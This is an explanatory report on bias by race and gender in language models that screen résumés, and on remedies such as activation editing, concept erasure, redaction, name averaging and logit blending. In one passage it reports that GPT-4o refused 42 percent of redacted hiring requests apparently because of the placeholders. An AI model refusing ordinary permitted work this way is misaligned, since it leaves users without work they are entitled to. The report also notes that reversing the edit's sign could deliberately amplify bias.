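Fuentes and Mueller then steered the models while the models judged 111 IT résumés. Each résumé appeared under four names signalling different combinations of race and gender. The table shows the share of candidates the models chose to hire.

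| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 95% | 99% |

Steering along the expert direction could clearly change hiring decisions. But in the detailed results, neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender without steering. These results do not support the main text's conclusion that internal signals differed between groups in the hiring task.

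Llama's results also show why steering is an unreliable test of how a model normally makes decisions. Steering Llama towards "expert" made it hire more people, yet the candidates it rejected without steering often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. This comparison is rough because Llama rejected only 21 of 444 applications, but it suggests that a direction can control a decision when researchers amplify it, even if it doesn't explain the model's normal decisions.

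Internal signals and decisions can also change together. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, which Tripathy and Buckmann could not do with Gemma. Post-training made the advantage for female and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In the open model Olmo-3-32B, they also measured how much each trait contributed to the decision at each layer. By the last layer, post-training had shifted the contributions of gender and race by 0.267 and 0.440 in favour of female and Black candidates, and the contribution of disability by 0.083 against disabled candidates.

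These shifts match the changes in decisions, so the internal measure seems to track something the models use. Post-training increased the influence of all three traits here, which is evidence against the idea that it only suppresses bias. The increase may be partly due to the models learning to do the task, because before post-training they hardly responded to qualifications either. The bias was visible in the decisions, so an ordinary audit would have found it.

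*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch in models that process images as well as text. When a worker's gender was unclear, some models represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female internally but often called them male when forced to choose. These answers were skewed too, so the study does not show hidden bias behind fair decisions. But the paper notes that some systems use a model's internal representations without asking it for an answer. If an employer ranked résumés by comparing their representations, a gender association that remained in the model could affect the ranking even if the model's answers were fair.

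None of these studies ran the removal or prediction test on a model whose decisions looked fair. Even if such a test showed that retained information was affecting decisions, erasing it could leave the model less able to recognise racism, which may require representing race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that debiasing methods that suppress sensitive concepts can make a model worse at detecting bias.

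## Editing a model's internal representation of race and gender

A company that runs its own copy of a model can try internal editing, which leaves the applicant's name in the prompt but changes the model's activations to weaken the name's influence. Karvonen and Marks tried this, as did Nguyen and Tan, after both pairs found that fairness instructions did not reliably make decisions fair. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated the race and gender gaps in four open models, even with prompts unlike those used to build the edit. Nguyen and Tan reduced bias by 38 to 58 percent in one small model, but their edit often failed when the prompt or the model changed.

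### Earlier methods of erasing a concept

Both edits come from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove one piece of information from a list of numbers and leave the rest unchanged. *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier, a program that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict a trait such as gender. It then removes the direction the classifier relied on and trains a new classifier on what remains. This usually takes many rounds because several directions can each carry part of the information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) got comparable results with a single well-chosen projection where the earlier method used 35 rounds, and it disturbed the remaining information less.

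*LEACE* (2023) supplied the theory. It proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing useful about a trait exactly when every group has the same average activations. A linear classifier's average output for a group is the same as its output for the group's average member. If the averages coincide, so do the average outputs, and under the usual (convex) measures of error the classifier can't beat a constant guess. For activations $x$ with overall mean $\bar x$, the edit is

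$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\bar x)$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the trait, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. This edit changes the activations less than any other edit of this general form that makes the averages equal. The paper also applies the edit to each layer of a language model in turn.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose half the members of one group have a value of −1 and half have 1, while everyone in the other group has 0. Both groups average 0, but distance from 0 identifies the group perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that a small neural network could still recover facial attributes after researchers applied LEACE to numerical representations of face photographs. The network scored 0.86 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Language models are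 neural networks too, so they might also be able to use information that a linear edit leaves behind.

Newer methods try to remove this remainder. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of online biographies. Accuracy at identifying professions from the edited representations was 13 to 18 percentage points higher than with competing methods at about the same level of erasure.

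### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks used a simpler edit, which they built from one kind of text and tested on another. The building material was the set of short, invented decision prompts from Tamkin and colleagues, and the test material was real résumés. At each layer, they carried out four steps for each trait:

1. They averaged the activations over prompts about each group, for example white and Black applicants. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
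2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation $\sigma$, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. They then scaled the result to length 1, which gives the direction $u$.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along $u$ and took the midpoint, $b$.
4. While the model processed an application, they moved every activation to that midpoint along $u$.

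In symbols, with $\langle v,u\rangle$ for the position of an activation $v$ along $u$, the midpoint and the edit are

$$b=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big)$$

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

Race and gender each have their own direction and midpoint, and the edit subtracts both corrections. It applies to every token and every layer.

Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 3 and −1 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 1. The edit subtracts $1.5u$ from the activation of an applicant at 2.5 and adds $1.5u$ to that of an applicant at −0.5, which moves both to 1. Later layers can no longer use the race direction to tell the two applicants apart. The edit doesn't change the parts of the activations perpendicular to that direction.

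Setting every position to 0 would also make applicants equal along the direction. But 0 is much closer to −1 than to 3, so everyone would resemble the second group, and in some models 0 may be far from both groups. When Karvonen and Marks tried this simpler version, it worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

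The edit does not satisfy the condition in *LEACE*, because it divides by the standard deviations to choose a direction and never undoes that rescaling. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 4 in one number and by 1 in another, and these are also the standard deviations. Division makes both differences 1, so the edit treats the two numbers equally and subtracts 2.5 from each original difference, leaving 1.5 and −1.5. A linear classifier could still tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks were trying to remove only the influence of race on the decision, not the model's entire concept of race, so their method should be judged by its effect on decisions.

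### Results on résumés

With Meta's company details in the prompt, the four open models had racial gaps of 2.1 to 11.6 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them, including those that combined General Motors' details with an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The results for gender were similar. Every prompt also contained a fairness instruction, so the experiment does not show how well the edit works alone.

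The most informative test used the anonymised résumés on which the models had favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse. The edit greatly reduced these gaps too, although it wasn't built using colleges. This is an advantage over deleting names, and it suggests that the models had been responding at least partly to the race that a college implied. The edit might still miss other proxies, since a historically Black college is an unusually clear indicator of race.

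The edit also gives evidence on whether hidden information affects decisions that look fair. With a simple prompt, where the racial gaps were already close to zero, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. When the prompt included company details, the same edit removed most of a much larger gap. The race direction therefore seems to have had a much larger net effect with company details, although average acceptance rates can't rule out opposing effects that cancelled out under the simple prompt.

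Karvonen and Marks also looked for a way to predict which models would become biased. Among models that looked fair under simple prompts, larger gaps tended to appear later in those where more of the strongest influences on the decision were features related to race or gender. They treat this result as exploratory because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. Their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

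### The cost to general ability and to decisions

The researchers checked whether the edit damaged the models by using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The table shows the scores with and without the edit, and the share of candidates each model accepted when the prompt contained Meta's details.

| Model | MMLU, no edit | MMLU, edited | Accepted, no edit | Accepted, edited |
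|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The losses on MMLU range from 0.1 to 3.7 points. A drop of 3.7 points suggests that the edit changed more than the model's representation of race and gender, though a company that used the edited model only for screening would not care much about lost general knowledge.

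The changes in acceptance rates are more worrying. Karvonen and Marks say that they primarily reflect the correction of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, its average acceptance rate of 53.5 percent and the gap of 10.3 points between the groups imply that it accepted about 59 percent of Black candidates and 48 percent of white ones. Raising the white rate to match the Black rate would have brought the average to 59 percent. It rose to 67 percent, so the edit must have made the model more lenient towards both groups. Mistral's average fell to 33 percent. It had accepted about 46 percent of Black candidates and 34 percent of white ones, so nearly all of the drop was in the acceptance rate for Black candidates.

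An employer could compensate by adjusting the cut-off, but it is harder to tell whether the edited model still picks good candidates. Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Nguyen and Tan could measure this, because they had no record of who would have done the job well. In medicine, where predictions can be checked against a correct diagnosis, erasure can make a model look fairer by making it less accurate. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) applied many erasure methods to chest X-ray models and found that gaps between groups sometimes shrank, even to zero, as diagnostic accuracy fell. With several methods, including LEACE, a classifier could also still recover more demographic information than the researchers had expected.

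### Locating race by swapping activations

Nguyen and Tan looked for the part of the activations that represents race by testing which part makes the model treat one applicant as if they had another applicant's name. In one of their examples, Gemma 2B admits Scott to Harvard with a grade average of 3.46, eight clubs and two strong letters, but rejects him when his name is changed to Deandre. If some part of the activations represents race, copying only that part from the activations for Deandre's application into those for Scott's should also change the decision to a rejection.

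Let $H(t)$ be the activations for the applicant under test and $H(s)$ those for the applicant who supplies the name. For a candidate subspace $R$, which is a set of directions, let $P_R$ keep the part of the activations inside $R$ and $P_R^{\perp}$ the part outside it. The swap produces

$$H(t)'=P_R^{\perp}H(t)+P_R H(s)$$

For example, if each activation had three numbers and the second represented race, replacing the second number in (5, 2, 7) with the one from (1, −4, 3) would give (5, −4, 7).

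A training procedure called distributed alignment search adjusts $R$ to make the decisions after a swap match the decisions the model makes when researchers change the name in the prompt. The two applicants in a pair can have different qualifications, so a subspace that also copied grades or experience would often give the wrong answer. For Gemma, the best match was 85 percent for university admissions, at layer 10, and 84 percent for hiring, at layer 12, both at the last token of the prompt. Guessing would give about 50 percent. Llama 3.2 3B never exceeded 74 percent.

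To remove bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over applicants of all races. For example, if the second number were 2, −4, 0 and 6 for four applicants, each would get 1. They compared this with deleting the subspace, deleting a random subspace of the same size, and averaging the entire list of activations. The table gives Gemma's bias scores, as defined in the section on instructions, and the changes in its acceptance rate in percentage points.

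| Edit | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: change in acceptance | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
| Average the race subspace | 5.75 | +5.0 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.60 | +7.6 | 0 | −64.4 |
| Delete a random subspace | 0 | −55.4 | 0 | −64.4 |
| Average everything | 11.94 | −0.8 | 29.30 | −23.8 |

Averaging the race subspace worked in both tasks, though it overcorrected in admissions. In hiring, the difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates fell from 7.5 points to 1.5. But the remaining bias score of 5.31 means that race still changed the decision for 11 to 12 percent of the sets of qualifications, even though the acceptance rates were nearly equal. In admissions, Gemma admitted 62 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants before the edit, and 57.5 percent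 of white applicants and 63 percent of Black applicants after it.

Deleting the race subspace made Gemma reject every job applicant, and so did deleting a random subspace. This is probably because so much was deleted. The race subspace takes up about a quarter of the activation space at that point (500 of 2,048 dimensions), so it almost certainly holds more than race. Zeroing a single direction also badly impaired the Gemma-3 models in the other study. In both cases, substituting a typical value did less damage than substituting zero.

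The method did worse on Llama. Averaging lowered its admissions bias score from 14.20 to 9.58 but raised its hiring bias score from 26.79 to 37.84. Llama had accepted 83 percent of Asian job applicants and 50 percent of white ones, and after the edit it accepted 20 percent and 85 percent. Nguyen and Tan attribute the failure to Llama's weaker representation of race. A company that applied the edit to hiring without auditing the results would have replaced a bias against white applicants with a larger one against Asian applicants.

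### When the task or the prompt changed

The researchers then tested whether a subspace found in one setting would work in another. These are Gemma's results from averaging the subspace.

| Subspace found in | Applied to | Bias score | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 → 2.67 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, prose | Admissions, bulleted list | 9.50 → 3.11 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, bulleted list | Admissions, prose | 10.94 → 6.44 | +2.1 |
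| Admissions, name only | Admissions, race stated | 22.32 → 4.83 | +20.5 |

The worst failure came when the same kind of profile was presented as a bulleted list. Acceptance fell from 41 percent to under 4 percent, so the bias score again fell because Gemma rejected nearly everyone. Oddly, a subspace found with lists did work on prose. The prompts differed in more than format. The prose version included an instruction to be very selective and a university acceptance rate of 1 percent, while the list version included a rate of 20 percent and an instruction only to consider carefully.

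Some of the apparent successes are also doubtful. In the transfer from admissions to hiring, deleting a random subspace lowered the score almost as far, to 3.95, with a similar change in acceptance. When the prompt stated race, averaging all the activations did about as well as averaging the race subspace. Neither result therefore shows that the subspace captured something about race that holds across tasks. No transfer worked in Llama.

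### Why one edit may have carried over better

No one has run both methods on the same model and prompts, so any explanation for the difference is conjecture. The results may differ because Nguyen and Tan edited a single layer at the last token, so later layers could still copy information about the name from earlier tokens. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which left no unedited copy. Averaging everything in Nguyen and Tan's experiment gave all applicants the same activations at the edited layer and token, yet Gemma's admissions decisions hardly changed, which suggests that later layers recovered the details from the rest of the prompt.

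Research on other models fits this account. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of an object's spatial extent at one point in a model, but one sub-layer later the measure was almost as readable as it had been before the erasure. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) erased persona information across a band of layers, at every position from the question to the answer, so that the model could not restore it within the band by attending to the start of the prompt.

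If the model recovers race and gender from the prompt after an edit, that would explain why bias persists, but not why Gemma rejected almost everyone when the profile was a list. The size of the edit is a more likely explanation for the rejections. If the 500 dimensions also carry information about grades and clubs when the profile is a list, averaging them would make strong applicants look like weak ones. Moving activations along one direction for each trait is much less likely to disturb that information.

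The training material may also matter. Karvonen and Marks averaged over many kinds of decision, which should cancel out effects specific to one prompt, whereas the alignment search learned from a single template at a time. They also used models four to 14 times as large, and larger models may represent race more consistently.

Finally, some tests were harder than others. The résumé prompts varied in company, selectivity and how they signaled race, but they shared one basic template and ended with the same yes/no question. An edit that worked on all of these prompts might still fail on one formatted as a bulleted list.

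### Comparison with an instruction in medicine

Internal edits beat instructions in the résumé experiment, but a study of medical tasks found that this does not hold in general. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) edited two sizes of Gemma-2 using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of features. They found features that respond to mentions of Black patients and set those features to zero.

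In a simple task, the edit reduced stereotyping more than an instruction did. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model described a Black patient 88 percent of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64 percent, and the edit lowered it to 46 percent. The researchers then tested realistic tasks, such as judging from a hospital note whether a patient was at risk of a condition, changing only the patient's stated race. The edit had no effect in three of the five tests and a marginal effect in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference between races in four tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

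Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases, race is spread more widely and mixed with clinical concepts, so removing a few features accomplishes little. Tripathy and Buckmann raised a similar possibility when they found no separate race features in their mortgage model. Editing five layers at once did not help. This doesn't contradict the résumé results, which came from a different edit and different models, but it shows that success in a simple test is a poor guide to whether an edit will work in complex cases, as is also true of instructions.

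Further training is another sensible comparison for internal editing, besides an instruction. In a forum post about the résumé study, *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, Karvonen acknowledges not having tested it. Karvonen argues that training on the invented prompts used to find the directions might achieve little, because the models already treat groups equally on them. Karvonen also writes that hiring suits internal editing unusually well because the traits the model should ignore are known in advance and easy to isolate. For many other problems, earlier research often found that prompting worked better.

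### Limits on who can use the edits and for whom

Editing activations requires access to the model's weights, so Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models in their study, not the commercial ones. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet would have to rely on the developer to apply an edit. An employer that runs an open model can apply the edit itself, but it would need to recompute the directions each time it changed models, since they are specific to one model's weights.

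The résumé study covered two races, Black and white, and two genders. The midpoint between the Black and white averages does not by itself define a neutral position for Asian or Latino applicants, who may differ from both groups in other directions. The researchers suggest editing a subspace that covers several groups. Nguyen and Tan included four races, but their mixed results show that a larger subspace has its own problems.

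An edit also does nothing about a trait that nobody thought to include. The post-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than otherwise identical candidates. Extending the edit to disability would be technically similar, but ignoring disability is harder to justify because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for it. The same difficulty arises in medicine, where race is sometimes clinically relevant, and Ahsan and Wallace did not want to remove it from every judgment.

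It is also unclear how much either method would help with current models. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of either on a newer model. Fuentes and Mueller came closest by reusing the résumés, but they steered a representation of expertise and did not test the debiasing edit. *MANCE* (2026) tested erasure on 13 families of language models and measured how much information stayed readable, but did not measure whether decisions about applicants changed. *Fairness Pruning* locates neurons that respond differently to demographic traits in models of up to 3 billion parameters and leaves mitigation mostly to future work.

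Gao and colleagues found only small gaps in recent open models such as Gemma-4-31B, so an edit would improve little unless the gaps widen under more realistic prompts. Repeating the résumé experiment on those models, with and without the edit, would show whether the edit helps.

The same tools can create bias. Nguyen and Tan warn that someone could use a race subspace to manipulate decisions, and in affine editing this would only require reversing a sign. If the edit added the distance from the midpoint instead of subtracting it, groups at 3 and −1 would move to 5 and −3, doubling the difference between them. When Ahsan and Wallace amplified the feature for Black patients, the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race, so an outside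 auditor would need to inspect the code that runs the model or submit matched applications to the finished system.

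## Removing identity cues, correcting decisions directly and using other decision procedures

An employer that can't edit a model's activations can still control what the model reads and how its answer is used. It can delete names, average the model's scores over several names, or give the decision to a specialised model or a group of models. Unlike a fairness instruction, deleting names or averaging over them can guarantee that an applicant's name has no effect, but this guarantee doesn't cover identity cues elsewhere in the application.

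### Name removal in a Japanese hiring test

The June 2026 study *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compares an instruction with redaction on the same applications. The researchers took 60 real, anonymised American résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in Japan's standard format. Each résumé appeared under 12 female and 12 male names, all with the surname Sato, in applications for both a high-status job (finance manager or doctor) and a lower-status one (secretary or nurse). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B scored every version from 1 to 10.

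Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, equivalent to a one-point advantage in about one pair out of six. The gap was widest in GPT-4o and not statistically significant in Llama. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name, but the gap was still 0.14 points. Allowing for sampling error, the instruction probably removed at most about 40 percent of the gap and may have removed none.

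In the redaction test, an OpenAI privacy filter replaced every name with a placeholder. The advantage for women fell from 0.139 to 0.004 points. These figures exclude GPT-4o, which refused 42 percent of the redacted requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety training. A neutral label such as "Candidate 14" might avoid the refusals, but the researchers did not test one.

Redaction was almost certain to succeed in this design. The male and female versions differed only in the name, so redaction made them identical, and any remaining difference in scores was random. Identical prompts still received different scores 17 percent of the time. The more useful result is that men's scores stayed about the same, so redaction seems to have removed an advantage for women without making the models harsher or more lenient overall. The instruction's failure is less conclusive because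 the researchers tried only one wording.

Redaction requires only an ordinary interface to the model, so an employer can do it alone or a vendor can build it into a product. An employer that must audit its results by race and sex would still have to store that information separately.

### What a redacted résumé still reveals

The résumés in the Japanese test contained no other deliberate clues to gender, but real résumés often contain other clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested such clues in Singapore, using résumés without names that indicated ethnicity and gender only through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a particular group. Models identified the intended ethnicity and gender with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

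The languages listed on a résumé were enough for the models to identify ethnicity, but identifying gender took several weak clues together. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 on gender with only languages listed. Adding activities raised this to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. In the models' decisions, résumés suggesting Chinese men tended to do best and those suggesting Malay or Indian women worst. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points.

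Chen and Xiao found that it would not be enough for an employer to delete the languages too. They gave every résumé the same language line and varied only a passage about community involvement and interests. Models still identified the intended background 76 percent of the time. They were always right when the passage was explicit, and 9 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the model, when the hints were faint.

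Even so, those models' suitability scores hardly differed between groups, as noted earlier. The Singapore résumés used deliberately stereotypical details, which probably made the gaps between groups larger than ordinary résumés would produce. Deleting every possible proxy also removes useful information, because membership in a robotics club may be a clue to an applicant's skills as well as their gender.

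Descriptive wording is harder still to redact. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gender gap when they had a detectable effect. The rest came from descriptions such as "people manager" and "technical lead", which a name filter would not remove.

### Asking a model to decide as if it did not know

Instead of removing identity cues from an application, an employer might ask the model to imagine that they had been removed. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can do this. They adapted 65 decision scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and compared each answer with the same model's answer to a version that never mentioned race or gender. The table shows the average distance between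 the two answers in log odds, the scale used for the approval margin.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender stated, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Read a redacted copy, then decide from that alone | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the truly blind ones. The instructions narrowed some average differences between groups, and with the redacted copy no significant effect of race or gender remained. But the instructions also changed how readily the models answered yes, which the correlation check by Tamkin and colleagues would not have detected.

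Sending the redacted scenario to a new instance of the model, without the original in its context, did work. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for doing this, but the models used it in at most 35 percent of cases and often left "he" or "she" in the redacted text. When the researchers supplied the answer to a properly redacted prompt, the models mostly adopted it. An employer would do better to have its own software redact each application and submit it in a new conversation.

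### Averaging over swapped names

An employer can also neutralise a name by scoring the same application under several names and averaging the results. Suppose a model gives an application a 0.62 probability of approval under a white-associated name and 0.54 under a Black-associated one. The employer's software submits both versions and uses the average, 0.58, whichever name the applicant really has. With a cut-off of 0.60, the original scores would have approved the applicant with the white-associated name and denied the one with the Black-associated name. With the averaged score, both are denied.

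More generally, let $f(x,a)$ be the model's score for an application with name $a$ and other contents $x$. With a fixed list of $k$ names, the averaged score is

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(x,a_j)$$

The applicant's own name doesn't appear in this formula, so it can't affect the result, however biased the model is. For the guarantee to hold, the software must use the same list for everyone and change every title, pronoun and email address along with the name. If the model's scores vary at random, the software must also average enough repeated scores to make the variation negligible.

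Averaging does not correct bias that comes from the application's other contents, $x$. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges even on anonymised résumés, and swapping names would not have changed that. If attending a particular college lowers both scores in the example by 0.06, to 0.56 and 0.48, the average also falls by 0.06, to 0.52. Some swaps also produce odd applications, such as one that pairs a man's name with membership in a women's engineering society.

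Averaging avoids the placeholders used in redaction, which a model may refuse to process, but it multiplies the number of requests. An employer that can access the model only through an interface can still use averaging if the model returns a score. If the model answers only yes or no, the employer has to repeat each request and count the approvals.

Developers can instead train a model to respond similarly to matched prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this by encouraging similar distributions of reward for the two versions. Employers would then not need the extra requests, but they would lose the arithmetic guarantee. The paper warns that the reward model may itself respond to the name, and notes that some tasks require treating groups differently.

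### Different cut-offs for different groups

Neither redaction nor averaging ensures that groups succeed at similar rates. An employer could equalize the rates by setting a different cut-off for each group. In the earlier example, where group A's scores averaged 60 and group B's averaged 58, a common cut-off of 60 passed 50 percent of group A and 42.1 percent of group B. Lowering only group B's cut-off to 58 would pass half of each group.

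This requires only the scores and a reliable record of each applicant's group, so an employer could do it without access to the model's internals. But it equalizes selection rates by treating matched applicants differently. An applicant who scores 59 now passes in group B but fails in group A.

US law makes this difficult. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A language model's rating of a résumé might not count as such a test, but an employer that set cut-offs by race would still risk a claim of intentional discrimination. Lenders would run a similar risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

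A low impact ratio can be evidence against an employer, but the most direct way to raise it may be illegal. A change that applies to everyone is safer. In the example, lowering the cut-off to 50 for both groups would raise the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.94, although many more people would pass.

The timing of a change also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination. An employer is in a stronger legal position if it compares models and cut-offs before it screens anyone.

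### COFT: blending masked and unmasked prompts

Redaction discards identity information completely. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, describe a way to keep it but weaken its influence. Their method runs a model on two versions of a prompt, one complete and one with neutral placeholders over the sensitive words. For each new token, it blends the two sets of logits:

$$\hat z=(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{full}}+\lambda\,z_{\text{masked}}$$

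The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers found about 0.6 to be a good compromise between reducing bias and preserving performance. When the model can only approve or deny, the same formula applies to the approval margin. Suppose the masked application has a margin of 0.5, while the full one has a margin of 1.5 under one name and −0.5 under another. The blended margins are 0.9 and 0.1, so both applicants are now approved.

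The distance between the two names has shrunk from 2 to 0.8, or 40 percent of its original size. Only $\lambda=1$ would eliminate the distance, and for a one-word decision, setting $\lambda=1$ is the same as redaction. Blending makes more sense when the model must also write something that depends on the masked details, such as a letter to the applicant.

COFT then keeps only the tokens whose probability clears a threshold in both the blended and the masked version. The researchers set the thresholds on example texts so that the correct next token is kept at least 90 percent of the time on average. This guarantee requires new prompts to resemble the examples, and it covers one token at a time. Over a 20-token answer, the 10 percent risks could add up to a certainty of losing at least one correct token. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether two matched applicants receive the same decision.

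The practical results are better evidence. On the Utrecht hiring dataset, the method reduced the gap between groups' selection rates from 18.4 to 11.8 percentage points in Llama 2 13B and from 17.3 to 11.2 in Mistral 7B. The best competing method left gaps of 14.1 and 13.6. Scores on four tests of mathematics, science and common sense changed by less than half a point, and the models ran about 10 percent slower. Both models are old, and both still had large gaps.

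COFT does not require retraining, but it needs the logits for every token and control over which token comes next. Developers have this access, and so do employers that run an open model. An employer using an interface that reports token probabilities could blend one-word decisions itself. In every case, someone or something must find the words to mask.

### Keeping gender out of a model during training

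A company that trains its own scoring model can try to stop it from learning to use gender. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues presented a framework for this in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics. They used 24,000 synthetic profiles, each with a short biography and seven qualifications. One set of scores was fair, and another gave women lower scores than equally qualified men. They trained scoring tools on each set, using the older language models BERT and RoBERTa to process the biographies.

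The tools trained on the biased scores never received the candidate's gender, but they inferred it from the biographies and reproduced the bias. Women made up only about a third of the 500 top-ranked candidates.

The researchers tried two remedies. One uses integrated gradients, which estimates how much each word contributes to the score by adding up its effect as the input changes step by step from blank to real. They masked names and the influential words associated with one gender, then retrained the tool. These words included "husband", "children" and "family", which a filter for names and pronouns would miss.

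The other remedy attaches a second network that tries to guess gender from the scoring tool's internal numbers. Training makes the tool predict scores accurately while making the guess harder, by keeping this quantity small:

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\, I(z;f)$$

Here $I(z;f)$ is the mutual information between gender $z$ and the internal representation $f$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The table shows the results with BERT. The ratio is the smaller of the two genders' shares of the top 500 divided by the larger.

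| Training | Gender ratio in the top 500 | Share of the best candidates found |
|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 0.95 | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 0.44 | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, gendered words masked | 0.97 | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, gender hidden in training | 0.85 | 83.0% |

Both remedies raised the ratio above 0.8 and found more of the best candidates than the uncorrected tool. Fairness and accuracy improved together because the bias was an error the researchers had added to otherwise fair scores. Real hiring records come with no clean set of scores for comparison. The second remedy also left gender partly visible in the model's internal representation.

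Only a developer or vendor that trains the model can use this framework, and they need to know the gender of the people in the training data. The experiments don't show whether the framework would work on a large chatbot that judges applications from a prompt.

### A model built for hiring

Some vendors sell models trained to match candidates with jobs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared one of them, Match Score, with nine general-purpose language models. All the authors work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score, so they have a stake in the result.

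The study used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with a record of whether each candidate had succeeded, for example by reaching an on-site interview or receiving an offer. Software removed names and other personal details from every résumé. The prompt for the general models also included an instruction not to judge candidates by race, gender or other protected traits. A candidate counted as selected if their score was at or above the model's median.

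| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Lowest impact ratio by race | Lowest impact ratio by race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 | 0.603 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The paper reports that Match Score's impact ratios never fell below 0.906, but its detailed breakdown gives 0.897 for Native American men. The difference is trivial, and both figures are well above those for the general models.

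The general models' low ratios show that redaction and a fairness instruction together do not ensure equal selection rates, but they are not evidence that the models discriminated, because the applications were not matched and came from people with different qualifications. Match Score's accuracy is also hard to judge. If recruiters saw its scores when they chose whom to interview, the record of who succeeded would partly reflect those scores.

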